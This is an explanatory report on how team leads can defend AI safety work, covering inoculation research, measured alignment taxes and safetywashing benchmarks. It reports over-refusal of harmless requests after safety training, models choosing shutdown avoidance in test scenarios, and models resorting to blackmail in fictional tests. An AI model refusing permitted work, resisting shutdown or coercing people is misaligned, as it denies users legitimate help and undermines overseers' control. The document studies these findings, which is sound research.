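On antibiotics alone, belief fell by 1.06 points among the inoculated students and by 1.40 points among students who had read nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. The antibiotics essays were the originals from 1961, and some of their arguments may have sounded dated.

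The way the study excluded students could also make inoculation look more effective than it is. Fransen's group left out 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after reading the essays, because the theory concerns strongly held beliefs. If the refuted counterarguments persuaded a few students, this rule would have removed them from the inoculated group, whereas an engineering team would still include the people its safety message had put off.

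Earlier experiments had similar results. In a 2010 meta-analysis, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation protected beliefs better than no message (Cohen's d of about 0.4) and better than a supportive message (d of about 0.2). Fransen and colleagues, who include Rains, note that only about half of the pooled studies compared inoculation with a supportive message. The meta-analysis includes none of McGuire's own experiments because their published reports lacked the necessary statistics.

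The protection fades with time. Waldorf (2021), in *COVID-19 IS REAL*, reports that Banas and Rains found little difference between delays of up to 13 days, but weaker effects after that. A message that an engineer reads on joining a project may therefore offer little protection at a launch six months later. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments on misinformation with 11,759 people. They found that text and video lessons could still work after a month, and that boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the effect last longer. A lead could similarly send a short reminder about a week before each release review.

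The Dutch experiment used beliefs that nearly everyone shares, though many other inoculation studies have used more contested topics. Engineers have usually heard objections to safety tests many times, so they may already have some of the defences that inoculation is meant to create. They may also have found the objections convincing. Banas and Rains found that inoculation can still influence people who initially disagree, but less than it influences people who already agree.

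### Rejecting bad arguments and accepting good ones

Some tests aren't worth six weeks, so a lead should want engineers to accept good arguments for skipping a test and reject bad ones. A message that only made them stubborn wouldn't achieve this.

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell these outcomes apart. Let H be the share of bad arguments that an engineer rejects and F the share of good arguments that the same engineer rejects. The engineer's ability to distinguish them is:

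d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. Suppose an engineer rejects 60% of bad arguments and 40% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 0.51. After some training, the engineer rejects 75% of bad arguments. If the engineer now also rejects 57% of good ones, d′ is 0.50, so the training has only made the engineer more suspicious. If the engineer still rejects only 40% of good ones, d′ has risen to 0.93.

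*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Games and videos that teach people about misinformation made them better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more sceptical in general. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham had reanalysed studies of the games and concluded that players mostly became more suspicious of all news. The newer analysis has far more data, though one of its authors, Sander van der Linden, helped develop some of the games.

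This is encouraging for general lessons in spotting manipulation, but it doesn't carry over directly to a message that defends one particular test. Fransen and colleagues distinguish lessons about manipulation, which teach people to recognise a trick, from McGuire's method, which strengthens a belief they already hold. The Dutch students were resisting essays full of strong arguments, and the method doesn't depend on the belief being right. If a better test becomes available, an inoculated team could be slower to drop the old one. A lead can reduce this risk by refuting one specific bad argument and saying what a good argument would look like.

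### Inoculation at work

The closest attempt to use inoculation for workplace safety comes from American coal mining. Westerman, Margolis and Kowalski-Trakofler (2011), in *Inoculating for Underground Coal Mine Emergencies*, propose that trainers should establish a threat, give workers some tools for dealing with it, and have them practise coming up with more. They illustrate the idea with Jack, a factory worker who believes in following safety procedures exactly. The trainer warns Jack that people who think the procedures slow them down may try to talk him out of following the rules. Jack then hears about someone who was careless with the procedures and got hurt, which gives him an answer to those people.

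Jack's case closely resembles that of an engineer under deadline pressure, but it is only an illustration. The training the three researchers had actually built prepares miners for up to four days in a refuge chamber, a sealed shelter with air, food and water. The threat there is physical and emotional distress rather than persuasion.

Margolis, Westerman and Kowalski-Trakofler (2011), in *Underground mine Refuge Chamber Expectations Training*, tried this training on 336 miners at a Pennsylvania mine. The miners gave it average ratings of about 4 out of 5 or slightly higher, and at least 96% answered five of the six factual questions correctly. But the study had no control group and no test beforehand, so the miners may have already known the answers.

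The sixth question is the most informative for inoculation. The researchers wanted to correct the common belief that people panic in emergencies, so the training included a recording of a miner saying there had been no panic in the shelter. Afterwards, 93% of the miners still answered that miners could be expected to panic. Some of them may have thought the question was whether anyone might panic. Even so, the 12-minute presentation doesn't seem to have changed a belief that most of them probably already held. Engineers who are already sure that a test is a waste of time may be equally hard to persuade.

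Researchers have also tried inoculation on other attitudes at work. In 2016, Sims tried to protect attitudes favouring diversity and failed. *Inoculation in Organizations, the Workplace, and Small Groups* (2026), a handbook chapter, reviews applications to recruitment and retention, organizational commitment, diversity, small groups and other areas, but doesn't list safety among them.

Two experiments on students tested whether inoculation could get people to act, and neither found an effect. Waldorf gave 156 students either a message about COVID-19 safety guidelines or a short history of sushi. On a five-point scale, intentions to follow the guidelines averaged 3.61 after the first text and 3.58 after the second. Beliefs about the disease were just as similar.

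Waldorf's experiment is weak evidence against inoculation, however, because no attack on the belief followed the message. Even an inoculation that works perfectly might make no difference until someone challenges the belief. The message also refuted very little. It included a warning that groups were spreading unscientific claims, but consisted mostly of assertions that the disease was real and requests to wear masks and keep a distance.

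*Inoculating Resolve* allowed more time for real challenges to arise. In early 2020, 137 students took part in the first stage, and most had already made a New Year resolution. Some of them read a 214-word message about challenges to keeping any resolution and how to prepare for them. About a week or more later, 99 students finished the study by answering further questions. Those who had read the message rated their confidence in keeping the resolution at 82 out of 100, compared with 77 for those who hadn't. They rated their intention to keep it at 81, compared with 82. Each group had fewer than 50 people, which gives the difference in confidence a margin of error of about 7 points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

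The message did make students more apprehensive. Those who had read it gave the prospect of meeting such challenges an average of 3.31 out of 7 for how threatening, risky or scary it was, compared with 2.66 among the rest. But they were no keener to defend their resolution (2.39 and 2.40). The pandemic also reached the students towards the end of the study. The message was deliberately general enough to fit any resolution. A general reminder that "there will be pressure to cut corners" could likewise fail by worrying engineers without telling them what to do about it.

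A plan to run a safety test is more like a New Year's resolution than a belief about antibiotics, because it requires effort later, when other things compete for the same time. People who give up on a resolution have seldom been argued out of it, so refuting arguments against a safety test may do little to help engineers carry it out.

### Why cheerful agreement may not last

Framing matters to inoculation because inoculation depends on an uncomfortable warning. In studies from the 2000s, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that anger strengthened resistance to later persuasion, while happiness weakened it. A lead who presents safety as good for customers, careers and the product puts the team in a pleasant mood and gives them no reason to prepare for an argument. They may agree readily, then give in to arguments against safety work when the deadline approaches.

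This is an inference from several separate findings. None of the experiments described here compared gain-worded with loss-worded inoculation messages or tested either under a real deadline. The Dutch experiment supports one part of it, since the supportive essays won more agreement than the inoculating ones but lost it when the attacks came. But those essays were one-sided, and a one-sided message need not be cheerful. A grim memo that lists only the dangers of an untested model is also one-sided, and it would leave engineers no better prepared for the argument that "the last ten models were fine".

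Loss framing warns engineers about accidents, whereas threat, in McGuire's sense, is the danger that someone will change their minds. A lead can warn of that danger in a message that otherwise describes only benefits: "This test is why hospitals trust our model, and in June someone will tell you to skip it." The finding that frightening postcards didn't increase coal miners' use of ear protection doesn't count against inoculation, because those postcards warned of hearing loss, not bad arguments.

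If the inference is right, adding an objection and its answer to a safety message should help more than changing its framing from gains to losses. The lead also wouldn't have to frighten anyone.

Anger is harder to use at work than in a laboratory. Waldorf notes that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them can come to think worse of the person who made it. In the Dutch study, that person was the writer of an anonymous essay. On an engineering team, it would be a product manager whom the engineers see every day and who may sometimes be right. The harm from provoking anger at that manager could outweigh the benefit of the extra resistance.

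### An answer to "our competitors ship without this test"

A message along these lines would follow the theory without trying to make anyone angry:

> In the last two weeks before launch, someone you respect will probably tell you that our competitors ship without this test. You may find it convincing, because we'll be late and everyone will be tired. It may be true. But we can't see everything our competitors test, and if they skip this one and nothing goes wrong, that is weak evidence that skipping it is safe. A flaw that causes harm in one release out of a hundred usually won't show up in ten. In March, this test found a flaw in our own model that every other test had missed. If someone shows you that a cheaper test catches the same flaws, please listen, because that would be a good reason to drop this one. Before Friday, write down one other argument you expect to hear and how you would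 answer it. If anyone asks you to skip the test, call Dana, who can hold the launch.

The warning comes first and gives a specific time, because a general warning did not help the students with resolutions. The message says that the claim about competitors may be true and disputes only the conclusion, so engineers who later learn that a competitor does skip the test will have no reason to distrust the rest. The flaw found in March has to be real. If the test has never found anything that other tests missed, the lead should ask whether it belongs in the schedule before trying to protect it.

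Asking engineers to write their own answers follows Westerman and colleagues' advice about practice. Writing may not add much, since the results of McGuire's original experiment were about the same whether people wrote or only read. But it takes five minutes, and the lead learns which objections the team finds hardest to answer.

A message like this can backfire by teaching people an excuse they hadn't thought of, as happened with some of the warnings that Erev and colleagues studied. The risk seems small for an argument about competitors, which most people in the industry have already heard. It would be larger for an obscure technical reason to skip a test, so a lead might do better not to mention such reasons until somebody raises them.

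### Pressure that isn't an argument

The main objection to preparing engineers this way is that they may skip tests because of incentives and authority, and learning to refute arguments doesn't change either one. An engineer can know why "our competitors ship without it" is a bad argument and still skip the test because a bonus depends on the launch date.

Westerman and colleagues suggest that inoculation might have helped to prevent the Challenger disaster of 1986, but their own account supports the objection. The space shuttle's engineers knew that the launch wasn't safe in such cold weather, but managers, under pressure to produce, reversed the recommendation to halt it. On that account, the engineers needed the power to stop the launch, or someone with that power who would listen, rather than a better answer to the case for launching.

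The training that the three researchers sketch for such cases partly reflects this. Workers would hear the Challenger story, but they would also get the name of a senior person who will take their concerns to the decision-makers. For a steelworker who expects the boss to object to shutting down a production line, the researchers suggest pointing to a company statement that ranks safety above production. The contact and the statement change what a worker can do, and would help even someone who had never heard a refutation. The same goes for Dana in the sample message. If a company sent that message and fewer engineers skipped the test, Dana might deserve most of the credit.

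Refutations could still have some influence on people with authority. Managers need reasons they can give to others, and "our competitors ship without it" is easier to say in a meeting than "my bonus depends on this". If everyone in the room already knows what is wrong with the argument about competitors, the manager has to find a better reason or give the real one. Inoculated people are also more likely to talk to others about the issue, mostly to argue for their side, according to work by Bobi Ivanov and colleagues cited in *Inoculating Resolve*. It is not known whether either effect is strong enough to delay a launch.

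A lead can get some idea of which problem the team has by asking engineers why they skipped tests. A refutation might help those who came to believe a test was pointless, but it won't help those who skipped one on a manager's orders unless somebody is willing to overrule the manager.

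## What safety work costs and when it pays for itself

Arguments for and against safety work often rest on factual claims, such as "safety slows us down" or "safety makes a better product", which a team lead can check before choosing a frame. Since 2021 researchers have measured how several safety techniques affect a model's abilities. Some make a model more useful, and others make it much worse at reasoning. A few appear to leave abilities intact only because the usual tests don't detect the loss.

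### From a delay to a measured loss

The alignment tax originally referred to the development time that alignment adds. The EA Forum entry on the term cites a 2017 page about this added time by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a 2020 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Yudkowsky with the idea and Christiano with making the term popular. Christiano suggested either getting developers to accept the tax, for instance by persuading them, or reducing it through research. Changing how safety work is framed can only help with persuasion.

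It is hard to persuade developers to take precautions partly because they have to do so before a release. After an embarrassing failure, a company probably wishes it had taken more care. But before the release, *pop culture alignment research and taxes* argues, the danger of a faster rival is more salient, and so is the chance that the precautions will prove unnecessary.

According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, nobody has a reason to release the unaligned version of a system if there is no tax, while at the maximum tax, aligning the system eliminates all of its performance. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts safety proposals by cost, date and performance, which closely matches Leike's three taxes.

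Lost performance is the easiest of these to measure. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested a very light form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt made up of 14 fictional conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On programming problems, small models did much worse with the prompt than without it, apparently because it confused them. The two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did better with it. On a test of predicting words, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, but the formatting of the questions affected scores far more.

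The same subtraction works for safety training:

change = score after safety training − score before safety training

A change in score after safety work is a tax if it is negative and a bonus if it is positive. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the size of the drop, or as zero if the score doesn't drop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". That definition assumes that performance falls, which is what comparing the scores is supposed to test.

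*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes a measure that is easier to turn into money: how much extra computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If a model has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it has to write four answers instead of one for a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gets 40%, by counting the answer that the model would have written anyway.)

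### When alignment made a better product

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of safety training that made a model worse at some tasks but brought a much larger benefit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. Contractors wrote example answers and ranked GPT-3's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 further to give answers that the second model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

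The training lowered GPT-3's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation from French. The team recovered part of the loss by mixing in text like GPT-3's original training data. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still scored lower on reading comprehension and translation.

Few customers would have minded InstructGPT's lower scores on some public tests, because classification and question answering, which those tests tend to measure, made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for. On requests like theirs, evaluators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. A lead at OpenAI could truthfully have told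 colleagues that this work made a better product.

Later in 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that the effect of RLHF on performance depended on model size, as the effect of the prompt had. Small models performed much worse after RLHF, a loss known as the alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already been given extra training on code. If these results had held for every kind of safety training, the alignment tax would have disappeared as models grew.

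### Reasoning models pay more

They did not hold for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. One set of responses was a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The reasoning score averages results on competition mathematics, other mathematics and graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that the model answered harmfully.

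| Stage | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model on short refusals made it almost harmless but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. This safety training took only ten minutes on eight chips. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and roughly halved the harmful answers.

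Whether SafeChain looks like a loss depends on the reference point. The finished model scores 7 points below the reasoning model and almost 16 points above the model before reasoning training. An engineer who has just watched the score reach 63% will probably see a loss. A customer replacing the older model will see a gain in reasoning, but also nearly twice as many harmful answers.

Safety training can make a model less capable without making it safer. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on a second reasoning model, its science score fell by 8 points and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model's science score fell by only 1 point, but 42% of its answers were still harmful.

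A careful developer would probably see a smaller loss than these numbers. Huang and colleagues describe their procedure as simplified, and they trained the models only on safety examples. In two papers from 2026, the loss shrank when researchers changed the examples or mixed in other material.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage to reasoning came from training a model on text that another model or a person had written. They asked the model to put each safety example into its own words, then threw out rewrites that rambled or commented on the task. A 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after ordinary training on short refusals, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten examples. The average safety score was slightly lower with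 the rewrites, at 96.3% instead of 99.5%. The method helped much less with another set of safety examples, raising the reasoning score only from 40.7% to 44.1%.

Sun and colleagues trained on safety and reasoning problems together, and changed the training steps themselves. Each step nudges the model's parameters in some direction. Let s be the nudge that would improve safety and r the nudge that would improve reasoning. When the two partly oppose each other, so that s · r is negative, the method removes the part of s that works against r:

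s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r

For example, take s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 2). Then s · r = −2 and |r|² = 4, so s′ = (3, −1) + (0, 1) = (3, 0). The safety nudge keeps its full effect in the first direction and loses the part that would have harmed reasoning. The protection is exact only for very small steps, and larger steps can still do some damage.

The method nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. The average score across tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose by 1.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 in one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 in one with 14 billion. In the 7-billion model, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. Although average general ability changed little, the score on one programming test fell by 6 points. The method also takes more work than ten minutes of training on refusals, because it needs a second set of problems and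 a separate model to grade the answers.

### Adding good examples early

Another way to lower the tax is to start alignment work during pretraining, before the model learns to be an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. In scenarios that the documents didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%.

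The benefit remained after the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the extra documents.

Adding the documents lowered an average benchmark score of 49% by 2 to 4 points. Adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training gave most of the safety benefit and lowered the score by about 2 points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. They trained only one model per condition, so a difference of 2 points could be chance. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because a model that picks the right answer from two options may still misbehave when it works on its own.

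### Costs that reasoning tests miss

A mathematics test rarely contains anything that looks dangerous, so it can't show whether a model has become too quick to refuse. Safety training made Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model safer with almost no loss of general ability, but the model then refused 48% of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, up from 5%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. Ordinary customers would meet fewer refusals than this because most of their requests don't look dangerous, but doctors and security researchers might meet many.

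Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this kind of cost directly. They compared four open models with copies from which they had stripped the tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics, and a judge model picked the more helpful answer. For each language L:

cost(L) = P(judge prefers the stripped copy's answer | L)

The loss of usefulness was generally larger in the five other languages they tested than in English. On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of this loss. The aligned models did answer, but their answers tended to be less practical and to cover less. Users may never notice that an answer is slightly less useful, and a team that counts only refusals won't notice either.

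A safeguard can also seem to have little downside because it isn't engaging. The model Qwen3 seemed to lose little from its safeguards in several languages, but Yoon and colleagues found that they often didn't engage in those languages. A lead should check that a safeguard engages before telling colleagues that it has no downside.

### Filters against misuse

Companies can also screen a model's inputs and outputs without changing its general training. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, are separate systems that check requests and answers for help with things like chemical weapons. The first version, which Anthropic described in early 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model (Leike's "performance tax"). It also raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by about 0.4 percentage points. In January 2026 Anthropic described a version that added only about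 1% to the computing, because a first check that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more.

That helps anyone who wants companies to use such filters, but it doesn't make the filters profitable. A customer with no interest in weapons gets the same answers as before, slightly later or at a slightly higher cost. Someone arguing for the new version could accurately say that it costs the company almost nothing, but it improves the product only for customers who prefer a supplier with a lower risk of misuse.

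Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, accepted a visible loss of capability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

All of the framings from the start of this discussion fit these three numbers. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 9.5 points lower than the version that includes the material, but 48 points higher than its predecessor. It can also be described as failing twice as often as the version with the material (19% of the time instead of 9.5%), which sounds like a much bigger loss than a fall from 90.5% to 81%.

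The filter is meant to cause this loss. Attackers and companies that test their own defences need many of the same skills, so a lower hacking score makes the model less useful to both. A model that still passes 81% of the test remains useful to attackers. Moonshot accepted a modest loss for a modest reduction in one dangerous ability. Describing the filter as a gain for customers would mislead those who work in security, but it is fair to call it a gain for the public if the speaker also mentions the 81%.

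### Effort, time and the market

Development effort and delay are harder to measure, and the best figures are estimates by one person, Leike, who worked on InstructGPT. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he guesses that its total development cost was between 5% and 20% of GPT-3's. This is several times the 1.6% for computing because it includes researchers' time, contractors and software. Most of the effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so the tax should be a smaller share of the cost of bigger models.

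Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months. By the end of 2022, it could align a new model in about three because it could reuse data and code. Leike warns against assuming this trend will continue. Once models do work that people struggle to check, the old techniques will no longer be enough, and developing new ones could take longer again.

How much a tax matters depends on the competition. Customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch to a competitor, so Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more cautious safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He adds that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

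A company can bear a much larger safety tax, the added cost of safeguards, on AI systems it uses internally. Suppose an AI system does the alignment research for the next model, and without safeguards this would cost 1% of that model's development budget. A tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%, which is a lot of money but wouldn't drive customers away. Delays would still matter because the research has to keep up with the models.

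### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that researchers should stop treating "no tax" as the best possible outcome. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers would prefer, because there is so much money in it.
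2. If a safety technique also makes models more capable, competition will push developers to adopt it, including those who don't care about safety.
3. Some techniques already have this double effect. RLHF makes models both less toxic and more useful. Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, seems to improve both its problem-solving and its resistance to misuse.
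4. Better techniques of this kind probably exist. AE Studio's own favourite is to build concern for others into a system's goals, as some theories suggest that human brains do.

Researchers should therefore look for techniques that improve safety and capability together.

The claim about adoption has the most support. All the leading developers took up RLHF, and their customers' preferences are enough to explain why. The evidence about rewarding each step is weaker. AE Studio cites OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did about four times as well as an earlier model on a test of resistance to misuse, but OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had trained o1 that way. Building systems with built-in concern for others is a research proposal, and AE Studio itself calls the idea fairly speculative.

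AE Studio also surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers who had grants. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that one should avoid any alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities. Both statements are so extreme that even someone very worried about speeding up AI could reject them.

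### Useful is not the same as aligned

The main objection concerns what AE Studio compares. It points out that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than GPT-4-base, the version without the later training. But that training taught the model to answer questions as well as to refuse dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 50 for usefulness. Training it only to be helpful raises the score to 80, and training it to be helpful and harmless raises it to 77. Then:

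77 − 50 = (80 − 50) + (77 − 80) = 30 − 3

The safe version scores 77, which is 27 points above the base model but 3 below the model that a developer indifferent to safety would have built. A competitor would sell the version that scores 80, so the 3-point loss is the tax that matters in the market. In a reply to AE Studio, one commenter argued that if RLHF raters rewarded only helpful answers and ignored harm, the model's capabilities would hardly suffer and would probably improve.

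The measurements from 2022 fit the objection. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, although it eased in larger models. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but no less without that instruction. When Ouyang and colleagues explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones. Leike notes that customers' preference for InstructGPT doesn't reflect the effect of content restrictions, which may carry their own alignment tax.

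AE Studio replied that RLHF changes far more than whether a model says rude things, and that greater capability is part of how the technique works. That is a fair defence of RLHF as a whole, but a lead usually has to defend the harmlessness part, and the reply doesn't show that the benefits of that part make up for its drawbacks.

Another commenter pointed out that if a company knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement in capability, spending the money on alignment still costs it something, even when the model gets better. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That can only be settled by examining each technique separately.

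A more serious objection is that a technique can make today's models more useful while safe advanced AI remains harder to build than unsafe AI. Suppose unsafe advanced AI is five years away and safe advanced AI is eight. A new technique makes every model more useful and brings both two years closer. Safe AI arrives sooner, but developers can still build the unsafe version three years before the safe one, and everyone has two fewer years to prepare. If the technique speeds up careless developers more than careful ones, the gap widens.

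AE Studio accepted this point and said it favours only techniques that make safe systems easier to build relative to unsafe ones, not every capability gain from alignment research. With that restriction the argument is coherent, but RLHF no longer clearly supports it. A lead can truthfully say that RLHF made products better, but the results for reasoning models contradict the much broader claim that safety and capability go together.

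### When a gain frame would be true

Pre-release testing has no general tax rate, but a simple sum shows when it saves a company time. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious flaw, d the chance that the tests catch it, L the weeks that a withdrawal would cost and t the weeks of testing. Testing saves time on average if:

p · d · L > t

For the team with six weeks of tests, testing exactly broke even because the risk of a serious flaw was one in three, the tests would catch any such flaw, and a withdrawal would set the team back 18 weeks. If the tests catch only 80% of serious flaws, they save 4.8 weeks on average and take six. If the risk of a flaw is one in ten and the tests catch every one, "testing saves us time" is true only if a withdrawal would set the team back more than 60 weeks. These figures exclude harm to users, and preventing that harm may be the best reason to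 run the tests. When the tests take more time than they save on average, a lead should admit it and say that the tests protect users.

A company that delays a release loses income from customers who would have paid for the model as it is, and any benefit depends on what the team does with the time. Withholding a model gives up all the income from selling it, though the company may still use it internally. In both cases, most of the benefit can go to people who will never be customers. The table therefore shows whether the company itself gains, which is what phrases such as "safety pays for itself" imply. The entries for testing, delay and withholding rest on this reasoning because measurements like those for training are lacking.

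| Measure | Type of cost | Commercial benefit | Would a gain frame be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following training | Development effort, and some lost performance on public tests | Large, since customers strongly prefer the result | Yes, as a claim about usefulness. It doesn't follow that the model is safe |
| Misuse filters | Lost performance: refusals, thinner answers, weaker security skills or extra computing | Small for most customers, larger for those who worry about misuse | Sometimes. "It costs almost nothing" is often more accurate |
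| Pre-release testing | Time to deployment and staff effort | Fewer withdrawals and repairs after release | Only if the expected savings exceed the cost of the tests |
| Delay | Time to deployment | None from waiting, but some if the team uses the time to fix flaws customers would notice | Rarely |
| Withholding a model | All income from selling it | Avoided liability and scandal, and possible internal use | Usually not, because the public gets most of the benefit |

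## What happens when safety is justified by its benefits

A company rarely makes money by delaying or withholding a model. If a team lead always defends safety work by saying that it pays for itself, colleagues may conclude that they should stop any safety work that doesn't.

### The selection argument

The worry rests on four claims:

1. A company that approves safety measures only because they pay will reject the ones that don't.
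2. Some safety measures don't pay the company that takes them.
3. Some of these are among the most important for preventing serious harm.
4. Defending safety by its benefits makes a company more likely to approve only what pays.

If all four are true, arguing from benefits wins approval for some measures at the expense of others that matter more.

A company that approves only safety measures that pay will reject the rest, and the costs of delaying or withholding a model suggest that some measures don't pay. An unprofitable measure could also be the most important one. If a model has a dangerous flaw that nobody knows how to fix, withholding it may be the only measure that works.

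The fourth claim is the weak point. Let B be what a measure earns the company (negative if it loses money), H the harm it prevents to everyone else, and w the weight that decision-makers give to other people's harm compared with the company's money. They approve the measure if:

B + w · H > 0

Suppose holding back a model costs the company $5 million and spares other people $20 million of expected harm. If w is the weight the company gives to harm to others, it will hold the model back when −5 + 20w is above zero, which means w must be more than 0.25. A lead who points out a real benefit raises the company's estimate of the benefit, B, and this does no damage. The selection argument works only if talking about benefits also lowers w.

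### What AI companies choose to study

If companies favour safety work that benefits them, their publications should reflect it. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged whether each topic would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

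The largest group of papers (39%) was about using human feedback better in training, which also makes models more helpful to customers. Only one paper was about building deliberately misaligned models to study them. Such work could alarm the public, encourage new regulation and make a company legally liable for dangers it demonstrably knew about. No paper was about controlling an AI system that might be working against its developer.

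This is roughly what the selection argument predicts, with a large exception. Almost a quarter of the papers were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, which has indirect commercial benefits. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. The count also leaves out unpublished work and is now old. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, including its own, resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios, a result unlikely to help sell its models.

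*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as medical use, persuasion or misinformation. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but universities have no products to protect. Academics may neglect these problems partly because they can't get the data on deployed systems that such research needs. Even so, the small gap suggests that profit isn't the main reason for the neglect.

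### When a more capable model counts as a safer one

A company that wants safety to be profitable can also choose measures of safety that improve whenever its models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested how easily this could happen with the benchmarks researchers were using.

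They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and it gave each model a single capability score:

capability = weight₁ · score₁ + weight₂ · score₂ + … + weight₁₂ · score₁₂

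Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means both rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
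| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

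The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first four benchmarks correlate with capability tests about as strongly as those tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability.

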